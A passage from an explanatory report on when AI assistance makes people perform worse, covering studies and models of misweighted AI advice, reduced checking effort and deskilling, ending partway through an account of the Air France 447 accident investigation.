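# When AI Assistance Makes People Perform Worse: The Evidence on Collaboration Design and Training

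## The claim that assistance can make people perform worse

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an AI system share a task. Usually the system supplies a prediction, a draft or a warning, and the person decides what to do with it. The idea is about as old as interactive computing. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that people and machines, working closely together, would think in ways no human brain ever had. Doctors, pilots and programmers now work with such systems every day.

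Some economists and engineers argue that AI assistance can leave people performing no better than before, or worse, even when the system is accurate. They think the outcome depends on how designers divide the work and whether people are trained to do their part. Their standard example is the aircraft autopilot, which flies for hours without trouble and then, when it loses the data it needs, hands control back to a crew that is out of practice.

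### Two kinds of tool

In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, and James Manyika, an engineer and executive at Google, begin their argument for this claim by distinguishing automation tools from collaboration tools. An automation tool does a task by itself and needs no expertise from its user. Cash machines, dishwashers and automatic transmissions are examples; most new drivers never learn to use a clutch, with no ill effect. A collaboration tool relies on its user's expertise to work. A stethoscope is of little use to a layperson, and a chain saw is dangerous in untrained hands.

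Many products automate some tasks and help people with others. A car can change gear by itself while its blind-spot monitor helps the driver. AI can also do either, but in Autor and Manyika's view it can't do both at once in the same task. Which one it does depends on the design and on the user. They write that experts tend to use a chatbot to try out ideas they can check, while novices often treat the same chatbot as an oracle.

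An automation tool must work almost flawlessly. People wouldn't tolerate a lift that occasionally got stuck between floors, for example. A collaboration tool can be useful even if it is quite fallible, because users apply their own judgment to each reading.

Autor and Manyika claim that a tool that tries to automate a task and falls short also makes a poor collaborator, because it was designed to give the expert only an answer. Their example is CheXpert, a system that reads chest X-rays but lacks the patient's history. A radiologist who disagrees with CheXpert can only accept or overrule its output, with little basis for choosing, whereas two doctors who disagree about a scan can discuss it, find where they differ, and perhaps settle on a diagnosis that neither had considered.

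A person who must take over when a tool fails still needs expertise, but the tool has removed the daily practice that maintains it. This report calls the moment of taking over the "handover" and the loss of ability through lack of practice "deskilling". Deskilling is harmful when the failure is an emergency that someone must handle at once, as in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. It does no harm if the automation never fails or if the repair can wait. Autor and Manyika conclude that wherever people remain the last defence, someone must deliberately maintain their expertise.

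As a contrasting example, Autor and Manyika describe the head-up display, which projects the aircraft's speed, pitch and direction into the pilot's line of sight but does not fly the aircraft. If it fails during a landing, the pilot is already at the controls and does not have to take over. They write that airlines see fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than with automatic landing systems, but they give no figures.

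Their claim that collaboration is better covers only tasks that machines cannot yet do completely and in which human skill remains necessary. They acknowledge that it would be absurd to collaborate with one's gearbox. The mistake they warn against is automating too early, as General Motors did at a plant in Saginaw, Michigan, which it opened in 1984 as a nearly unstaffed "factory of the future". The robots fixed Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted each other, and the company closed the plant in 1992.

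Engineers who study safety-critical work have reached a similar conclusion. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) argues for testing people and AI together before anyone deploys a system, a procedure it calls Joint Activity Testing. The researchers explain in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that they recommend this because advice changes how a person thinks about a case. In their experiment, misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge patients whom they assessed easily without help. The nurses did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and the researchers do not attribute their errors to laziness or a conscious choice to let the machine decide.

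This mechanism differs from the deskilling seen with autopilot. Deskilling takes months or years, and in principle practice can reverse it. The nurses did worse while they were reading ten cases, which was too soon for their skills to have decayed. If both mechanisms are real, keeping people in practice will not be enough to protect them from bad advice.

### Three baselines

Whether assistance has made someone perform worse depends on the comparison. In an invented example, a doctor working alone gets 70% of diagnoses right, an AI system alone gets 80%, and the doctor with the system's advice gets 76%. The doctor does six points better with AI than without it, which is called an augmentation gain. But using the system's answers alone would be four points better still, so the pair has not achieved complementarity. Complementarity requires the person with AI to do better than both the person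 alone and the AI alone.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines the condition through the losses, or measured errors, of the human, the AI and the team on the same set of cases. Complementarity holds when

L(team) < min( L(human), L(AI) ).

When performance is measured by accuracy, the losses in the example are 0.24 for the team, 0.30 for the doctor and 0.20 for the AI. The team does better than the doctor but worse than the AI, so it does not meet the condition.

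An average can also hide where the errors occur. The breakdown below, also invented, shows one way the doctor's 76% could arise over 100 cases.

| | Correct among the 80 cases the AI gets right | Correct among the 20 cases the AI gets wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Doctor with AI | 74 | 2 | 76 |

The doctor follows the AI's advice whether it is good or bad. On the cases the AI gets wrong, the doctor's accuracy drops from 70% to 10%, but the doctor's overall score rises. A doctor who could tell when to defer would score 94, the AI's 80 plus the 14 that only the doctor gets right.

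The table separates three failures that people often confuse. The first is doing worse with AI than without it, which here would mean a joint score below 70. The second is doing worse than the AI would have done alone, as this doctor does at 76. How much that matters depends on whether the hospital could let the AI decide by itself. The third is making severe mistakes despite a good average score. Suppose that a mistake on one of the 20 cases the AI gets wrong does ten times as much harm as a mistake on any other case. Then the doctor's errors do 84 units of harm without the AI (24 ordinary mistakes and 6 severe ones) and 186 units with it (6 ordinary and 18 severe). Morey and colleagues worry about this third failure, which is why they object to judging a system by a single average score.

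On average, the published experiments resemble the doctor at 76%. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons and found that people did better with AI than without it, but that the combination did not outperform the better of the two working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers. It measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention, but the combination fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. A team that always followed whichever member was better overall would score zero on that second measure, so the typical team would have done better by following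 that rule.

The finding about the better of the two rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments also measure the AI alone. Still, the 2024 analysis gave similar results: a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23. It covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different studies.

These averages show that AI assistance does not usually make people worse at the task in front of them. But results varied greatly between experiments, so people may still perform worse in particular settings despite the average gain. The pooled figures also do not address the other two worries, because each effect size combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and the analysis cannot settle what happens to people's skills over time.

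The three baselines also help in interpreting the medical evidence in Autor and Manyika's essay, some of which Autor and Manyika misreport. They write that radiologists' accuracy declined when using CheXpert. The study behind that statement, now revised as *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), found no average improvement, rather than a decline.

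They also wrongly describe an experiment with AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis, as showing that a doctor working with AMIE outranked a doctor working alone on 30 of 32 measures. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE alone with doctors alone, in text-chat consultations with actors who played the patients. The result is therefore not evidence about collaboration, and if anything it favours automation.

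Their third medical example is closer to correct. They say that doctors reviewed AI models' suggestions before giving a final diagnosis, and that these pairs were the most accurate. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) did find that combinations of doctors and models beat either alone, across some 2,000 written cases. But the doctors never saw the models' output. The researchers collected the two sets of diagnoses separately and merged them with a weighted scoring formula. In roughly a third of the cases where a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had named it. People and models do err on different cases, so combining their diagnoses can improve accuracy. The study did not test whether doctors who read the models' advice could combine it with their own judgment as well as the formula did.

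### Errors in weighing advice

Agarwal and colleagues name two errors people can make in deciding how far to trust an AI's advice. Automation bias is giving the AI's information too much weight relative to one's own, and automation neglect is giving it too little.

Signal dependence neglect is the mistake of treating an AI's judgment as independent evidence when it rests partly on what the person has already seen. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and suspects pneumonia. The AI analyzes the same image and returns a high probability of pneumonia. The radiologist now feels much more certain, even though both opinions may rest on the same shadow.

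A person can add contextual information, meaning relevant facts that the AI lacks, such as a fever, a laboratory result or an earlier illness. This is the main reason to keep a person involved when the AI reads images better. Some designs, such as selective automation, avoid combining judgments altogether. The AI decides the cases where its prediction is nearly certain, and people decide the rest.

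### Why a good tool may bring no return

A hospital that buys a diagnostic system because it is accurate on its own expects accuracy near the 80% in the example. If its doctors stay at 70% with the system's help, the hospital is paying for both the software and the doctors with no gain in accuracy. Testing the system alone would not have revealed this in advance.

Often the system can't replace the doctors, because it lacks their contextual information or because the last few points of accuracy cost too much. In MIT Sloan's *What 2 MIT experts are thinking about AI and work*, the researcher Neil Thompson says that costs rise steeply from 80% to 90% accuracy and even more steeply from 90% to 99%. Many businesses, he says, set out to automate fully and then find that they cannot afford it. Such a business may well end up with the arrangement that Autor and Manyika warn against, in which people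 work with a tool designed to replace them.

If collaborative tools served firms better, one might expect firms to buy them and developers to build them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that the market supplies too few. They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They then sort new technologies into five kinds:

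- labour-augmenting technologies, which make workers more effective at tasks they already do;
- capital-augmenting technologies, which improve existing machines;
- automation technologies, which move tasks from workers to machines;
- expertise-levelling technologies, which let less expert workers do what once took a specialist;
- new task-creating technologies, which generate demand for skills that nobody needed before.

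They consider only the last kind unambiguously pro-worker. They illustrate the differences with imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One directs an untrained person step by step, which makes the mechanic's training worthless. Another suggests tests and procedures that help a trained mechanic handle harder faults, but it also helps junior rivals do the same. A third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a job almost no one holds yet.

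Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to the incentives of firms that buy AI. Workers can command high pay when production depends on what they know, so managers may prefer a technology that makes those workers replaceable. They may prefer it even if it lowers total output, as long as the owners' share grows by more than the output shrinks. Developers have also built their businesses around selling automation. Acemoglu and colleagues add an ideological cause, the AI field's long attachment to building machines that exceed all human abilities. They acknowledge that no authoritative estimates of the shortage exist, and they call their own reading an informal assessment.

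The economist Joshua Gans objects that the definition has conflicting implications. Expertise commands a high price because it is scarce, and a tool that spreads a capability makes it less scarce. By that reasoning, mass education would also fail the test, since it levels expertise. When few people could read and write, those few benefited from that scarcity, yet nobody concludes that universal schooling was bad for workers. Gans also wants economists to identify what the market fails to price before they recommend remedies, and he sees no clear connection between the paper's proposed policies and any such failure.

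He seems right about the definition. The charge about market failure is only partly fair, because the incentive to replace well-paid staff at the expense of output is a specific distortion that economists can measure. Either way, the dispute concerns wages and the direction of investment. A tool can improve a novice's diagnoses while lowering the specialist's pay, and Acemoglu and colleagues would not call such a tool pro-worker, even though its user performs better. Autor and Manyika's claim about performance depends on other evidence.

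### How far off full automation is

That claim rests on a forecast. In August 2025, Autor and Manyika expected that AI would not be ready to meaningfully automate expert work for most of the next decade. The forecast matters because, as they say, a tool that fully automates a task needs no human fail-safe. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues also doubted that machines able to do most human work were close.

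AI has improved quickly since then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long a person would need for the tasks that models can complete, and updated its assessment in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In medicine, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared the plans that the AI system AMIE made for patients over three visits with those of primary care doctors. AMIE's plans scored at least as well on all 15 measures. At the first visit, 95% of its plans were appropriate overall, compared with 72% of the doctors' plans.

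AI models have improved less at tasks that require judgment than at tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

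"Most of the next decade" now looks too long for many tasks whose results someone can check, but it remains plausible for work that depends on judgment or on facts the machine never receives. By Autor and Manyika's own reasoning, the case for collaboration no longer holds for tasks that AI comes to do almost flawlessly. Where a person must still be ready to step in, better AI makes part of the problem harder. A pilot or doctor whose system fails once in ten thousand cases has fewer mistakes to catch than one whose system fails once in fifty, but also gets far less practice at catching them.

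## Models of misjudged advice, reduced effort and lost skill

Free information cannot, on average, hurt a person who combines it correctly with what they already know, because they could always ignore it and decide as before. Good advice can still be wrong in some cases. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, formalize this by defining the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could get by using it, which cannot be negative.

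An AI's prediction gives people more information, so if they perform worse with it, there must be a further cause. They may combine the prediction wrongly with their own evidence. Or they may gather less evidence of their own, because they look less carefully when an AI has already checked or because they have forgotten how to look.

### Misjudged advice

Agarwal and colleagues describe the combining of advice in terms of odds. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. To take in new evidence, one multiplies the odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence turns up when a disease is present than when it is absent. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to attach a weight to each source. For a doctor who reads an X-ray and also sees an AI's prediction, the equation is

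log [ p(disease | own, AI) / p(no disease | own, AI) ] = b · log [ π(AI | disease, s) / π(AI | no disease, s) ] + d · log [ π(disease | own) / π(no disease | own) ]

Here p stands for the doctor's beliefs and π for the true probabilities. The left side is the log-odds the doctor arrives at. The middle term measures what the AI's prediction adds, and b is the weight the doctor gives it. In that term, s is the part of their own information that the doctor takes into account when judging how much the prediction adds. The last term is the log-odds that the doctor's own information supports, and d is the weight the doctor gives it.

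A doctor who combines everything correctly has b = d = 1 and allows for all of their own information. Automation bias means b is larger than d, and automation neglect means b is smaller. Under signal dependence neglect, s is empty because the doctor makes no allowance for shared evidence.

Automation neglect alone makes the AI less useful but does not make the doctor's decisions worse than they would be unaided. Suppose the doctor's own evidence gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of disease, or 80%, and the AI draws on separate evidence that also favours disease by 4 to 1. The correct combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. A doctor with b = 0.5 and d = 1 multiplies by only 2, the square root of 4, and reaches 8 to 1, or 89%. That belief lies between the unaided one and the correct one, as it would for any b between 0 and 1. So if the advice changes the doctor's decision, the new decision is the one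 a perfect reasoner would make.

There is no such protection with automation bias, because the doctor can overshoot. If the AI's separate evidence counts against disease by 2 to 1, the odds of disease should fall from 4 to 1 (80%) to 2 to 1 (67%). A doctor with b = 3 divides by 8 instead of 2 and gets 1 to 2 (33%). If treatment makes sense above 50%, the doctor would have correctly treated the patient without the advice but now decides not to.

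Signal dependence neglect can do harm even when the AI's prediction is sound. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray favours disease by 4 to 1, which takes the doctor from even odds to 80%. If the AI also returns 80% because of the same shadow, it has added no new evidence, and the doctor should stay at 80%. A doctor who counts the shadow twice multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. If the treatment is worth its risks only above 90%, that doctor will give it when they should not.

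The harm from that mistake depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a person acts when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. A threshold of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which implies that a needless treatment is nine times as harmful as a missed case. Among 100 patients like this one, 80 have the disease. If a missed case counts as one unit of harm, treating none of them does 80 units, and treating all of them does 180, because 20 are treated needlessly.

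The same mistake can make a person revise their judgment in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and the AI puts one patient's probability at 30%. By itself, that figure is a reason for more concern. But the doctor has already seen a large shadow on the patient's image, and the AI usually gives a much higher figure for patients who have such a shadow and are ill. Given the shadow, 30% is reassuring. A doctor who forgets that both judgments rest on the same image becomes more worried when they should become less worried. Agarwal and colleagues show that in cases like this the advice can only make the doctor's judgment worse.

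Underweighting the AI partly offsets double counting. In the example of the shadow, a doctor with b = 0.5 ends at 89%, just under the threshold, and rightly withholds the treatment. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made both mistakes. Training such people to trust an accurate AI more, without also teaching them which evidence they and the AI both use, could make their decisions worse.

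### How overlap determines whether AI helps

The damage from double counting depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A flag from either one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If the two work from separate evidence, flags from both raise it to 83%, which might justify treatment when neither flag alone would. But if both read the same image and always flag the same patients, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%, though a doctor who ignores the overlap will still believe it is 83%.

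To study the cases in between, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of clues about some unknown quantity. The person and the AI each have some of the clues and average their own to form an estimate. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. The person knows how accurate both estimates are, and their only mistake is to treat the estimates as independent. Amin and colleagues measure performance by the average squared error, so lower is better.

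The quality of a source is its precision, meaning one divided by the variance of its error. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's own evidence and τ_A for the AI's. The average errors are then

- person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
- person with AI: 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

When there is no overlap, the last term is zero and treating the estimates as independent is correct. The table gives the formulas' values for an overlap of 60%, with τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1. The final column shows what the same person would achieve by allowing for the overlap.

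| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, double counting | Person with AI, combining correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak AI makes the person slightly worse. Using its advice correctly would have cut the error by about 0.008, but double counting adds about 0.013. Amin and colleagues prove that the effect of assistance always equals the value of what the AI adds minus a penalty for misusing it. The middling AI produces complementarity, meaning that the pair does better than either member alone. The strong AI also helps the person, but it does better alone than the pair does.

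The boundaries depend on the overlap, λ. Below one half, advice always improves on the person's unaided work. Above one half, it helps only once the AI's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.4 in the table's case. If the overlap exceeds 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is 75% in the table's case, the assisted person is never the best option. The person should then work alone until the AI becomes more precise, and the AI should work alone after that.

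The formulas imply that advice can harm the person only if they already have more than half of the AI's evidence. The AI alone can outperform the assisted person only if it has more than half of the person's evidence. This second condition qualifies Amin and colleagues' conclusion that AI alone will eventually outperform assisted people if it keeps improving and they don't learn to use it better. For example, a doctor who learns most of what matters by examining and talking to the patient would still add something to a very accurate AI that reads images, even while double counting the image.

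The formulas also imply that double counting alone can raise the person's average squared error by at most 12.5%. The damage can be much greater among cases close to a threshold for action, as with the 100 patients above. But a steep fall in performance across all kinds of cases would suggest a problem besides double counting.

A more accurate AI does not necessarily overlap less with the information its users already have. More data of the same kind adds new and redundant clues in roughly constant proportion, so Amin and colleagues treat overlap as a feature of the field of work. The overlap changes when the system gets a new kind of input or when people start to look at different things. Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology study, concludes in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker AI can be more useful if it is trained on information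 that its users don't already see.

Shared evidence limits how much a person and an AI can gain from working together, even if they combine their answers perfectly. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) consider every rule that turns two answers, and the confidence behind each, into a joint answer, such as weighted voting. This excludes discussions in which the two sides arrive at a new answer. They argue that once the person and the AI make their mistakes on the same cases often enough, no such rule can beat the better of the two. For equally accurate members who do little better than chance, they put the cut-off at an error correlation roughly equal to that accuracy. Across 4,000 pairings of people and AI models on an image-labelling dataset, their predictions of team accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the results.

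The claim of a hard cut-off is probably too strong. Guo and colleagues give most of their proofs only in outline, and their formula fails when accuracy is far from chance. For two members who are each 80% accurate, it yields a cut-off of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. In the textbook case of two equally good observers whose signals follow a normal distribution, averaging the signals helps at any correlation below 1, but helps less as the correlation rises. Two observers who are each right 75% of the time reach 83% together if their signals are independent, 79% if the correlation is 0.4 and 76% if it is 0.8. A mistake in weighing the advice can easily erase a one-point gain.

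### Reduced effort

People can reason well about an AI's advice and still do worse work with it, because checking takes effort. In their 2025 paper "The Human–AI Contracting Paradox", Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School consider a firm that wants a worker to check an AI's output but can't see how carefully the worker does it. As the AI's errors become rarer, each check is less likely to find one, so the firm must pay the worker more to make checking worthwhile.

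Suppose checking an output takes effort that the worker values at $2, and the firm pays a bonus for every error caught. If 10% of outputs are wrong, one check in ten earns the bonus, so the bonus must be at least $20. If 1% are wrong, it must be at least $200. The firm pays the larger bonus a tenth as often, so its average cost is $2 per check in both cases.

The cost does rise sharply if the firm can judge only whether the final output is correct, because it must then pay for every correct output, including those the AI got right without help. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a worker who never checks anything is still paid for 99 outputs in 100. Checking raises the chance of being paid by only one percentage point, so the payment must be $200 to make checking worth $2 to the worker. The firm therefore pays $200 for nearly every output to get $2 worth of effort.

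The table adds one more invented figure, a loss of $1,000 for each error that reaches a customer, and assumes that a check always finds the error.

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Payment per output needed to secure a check | Expected loss per output without checks | Cheaper choice for the firm | Outputs that reach customers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $100 | Pay for checks | 0% |
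| 4% | $50 | $40 | Go without | 4% |
| 1% | $200 | $10 | Go without | 1% |

If this firm replaces an AI that errs 10% of the time with one that errs 4% of the time, its cost per output doubles from $20 to $40, and its customers start to see errors. It would do better to keep the worse system. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists this among the choices a rational manager might make, along with delaying the adoption of advanced AI or relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures. The firm in the table relies on the AI entirely at an error rate of 1%, which is sensible because its costs are then lower than ever. A $2 check on an output with a 1% chance of error is worth making only if the error would do more than $200 of damage.

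*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the argument. If p is the AI's error rate and pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. Even with spot checks or bonuses for high overall accuracy, the cost rises without limit as p approaches zero, as long as pay depends only on whether the final outputs are correct.

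These results assume that payments cannot be negative. If the firm could fine a worker $200 for each error let through, a $2 check would be worth making at an error rate of 1%, and the firm would have to compensate the worker only for the effort. Doctors and pilots face something like a fine, since errors can lead to lawsuits, lost licences or, for pilots, their own deaths. The paradox should therefore be weaker in medicine and aviation than in work such as labelling images for a few cents each. It does not vanish, though, because the expected penalty for skipping a check still shrinks as the AI improves, and at some error rate even a large penalty no longer outweighs the tedium.

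Yin and colleagues propose that firms plant errors in the AI's outputs. If a firm corrupts 10% of the outputs and pays the worker $20 for each planted error corrected, a check that costs the worker $2 pays for itself, however rare the AI's own errors are. This works only if the worker cannot tell planted errors from real ones without checking. They tested the scheme on survey and protein data but assumed that workers would respond rationally, and whether real people would do so is still unknown.

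Making the AI's errors easier to anticipate can also keep checking affordable. Wharton's summary recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time overall, but all its errors fall within a recognisable tenth of the cases. Within that tenth it is wrong 10% of the time, so the firm can get each of those outputs checked for $20 and leave the rest unchecked, at an average cost of $2 per output. Cachon regards knowing when to step in as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing the AI's output.

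Other economists have reached similar conclusions with different models. Susan Athey's model, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, concerns authority rather than pay. In her model, people work harder to inform themselves when the decision is theirs, so an organisation may do better to leave a person in charge even if the AI would decide better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models how a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse results because people try less hard when using it, and tests this on 181 recruiters. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers choose whether to hand a task to the AI and whether to verify the result. A better AI may not improve their work, because it may change those choices.

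However, putting less effort into each task can raise total output. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited time among projects. A better AI lets the worker spend less time on each project and complete more of them. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, total output rises as the AI improves. A worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI then lowers total output. A worker who underrates it spends too long on each project, so output still rises, but more slowly.

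That defence works for a firm that wants more reports or code. It applies less to a hospital ward with a fixed number of patients or a crew flying one aircraft, where no extra output can make up for a missed error.

### Lost skill

In the models so far, people misread the advice or choose not to check it, but they could still do the task as well as ever if they had to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why they may lose that ability. She wrote mainly about industrial control rooms and offered an argument rather than a mathematical model, but engineers still use it to think about cockpits and cars.

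She observed that designers automate partly because they regard human operators as unreliable. But they can't automate everything, so they leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator is left mostly with watching the system to see that it is working properly and taking over when it is not.

People are bad at monitoring automated machines. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A designer can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. A more fundamental problem is that operators must judge whether the machine is doing the job well, even though the company installed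 it because it does the job better than they do. If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, or decides faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over is no easier. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who is out of practice overcorrects, waits to see what happens and corrects again, where a practised one would bring the process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn what works by trying it and seeing the result. The operator also lacks a sense of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who has only been monitoring has no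 time to do this in an emergency.

Operators usually have to take over from the machine because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than the job ordinarily demands. Written procedures help only with failures that someone foresaw, and operators are there largely to deal with the others.

Bainbridge also saw that the problem could stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and drew on skills they had built up doing so. Their successors would never have had the chance to acquire those skills. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies similar reasoning to AI in the professions. Beginners used to develop judgment by struggling with methods, data and cases. If AI does that work for them, the people whose output gains most from it today may be the least prepared to lead their fields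 later. This is harder to reverse than forgetting, because these beginners have no earlier skill to recover.

Even if Bainbridge's argument is right, automation can reduce the total number of accidents. Suppose a process goes wrong 50 times a year and practised operators mishandle 2% of the failures, causing one accident a year. If automation cuts the failures to 5 a year, operators would have to mishandle more than 20% of them for accidents to become more frequent. If they mishandled 10%, five times the original rate, the plant would still have only half as many accidents. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. This example suggests that their good overall record may also make that investment the hardest to justify.

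### What each model predicts

The models differ about when the harm should appear, what should happen when someone takes the tool away, and what should cure it.

| | When the harm appears | If the tool is withdrawn | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged advice | Immediately, while people use the advice | Performance returns to its old level | Showing people what evidence the AI shares with them |
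| Reduced effort | As soon as people come to expect few errors | Performance recovers once people resume their old effort | Higher stakes, planted errors |
| Lost skill | After months or years, mainly when people must take over | Performance falls below its old level | Regular practice without the tool |

If double counting is the problem, people should do worse with advice that largely repeats what they can already see, and better with advice drawn from information they lack. The harm should persist even when they take their time and have a financial stake in the answer. Agarwal and colleagues' model also implies that people who combined information correctly would never do better when a free prediction is withheld. So if people decide some cases better without seeing the AI's prediction, as some forms of selective automation assume, they must be misusing the prediction when they see it.

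If AI assistance reduces effort, people should spend less time on each case and miss more of the remaining errors as the AI becomes more reliable, or as they come to believe that it is. Raising the reward for catching errors should restore their effort. In Qi and Wang's version of the model, the harm should also be concentrated among people who overrate the AI, and telling them how good it really is should reduce the harm.

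If Bainbridge's argument is right, people will perform worse when they take over from the automation, whatever happens to the total number of accidents. They should do worst at the parts of the job they practise least, and people who never learned to do the job by hand should do worse than those who did. Their attention should also lapse, which can look like low effort. But a bonus should make someone who has been slacking watch more closely, while doing little for someone who has already stared at a steady display for an hour.

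An experiment that measures only how accurate people are with AI can't separate these causes. Researchers also need to measure how accurate the same people are before they get the tool and after they lose it.

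## What aircraft accident investigations found

Accident investigators can reconstruct a real emergency, often second by second, along with what the pilots said to one another, but they cannot rerun the flight with a better-practised crew or a clearer display. Three cases come up most often in arguments about automation. On Air France 447, the autopilot switched off when its speed data failed. On Asiana 214, an automatic throttle stopped controlling the aircraft's speed and the pilots did not notice. On two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, software acting on a false sensor reading pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

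### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the automatic control of engine thrust disconnected a few seconds later.

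The French investigation authority, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders from the Atlantic seabed almost two years after the accident. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

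The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The co-pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

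The original fault was small and brief. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand display did so for at most 61 seconds. When the investigators simulated the first minute without the co-pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed height.

The BEA attributed the pilot's first pull on the stick to startle, made worse by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It could not establish why he kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on keeping the wings level, acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, or overwhelmed.

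The cockpit displays gave the pilots little help. The aircraft's computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but no message reported this to the crew. The messages that appeared listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and quickly replaced one another. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

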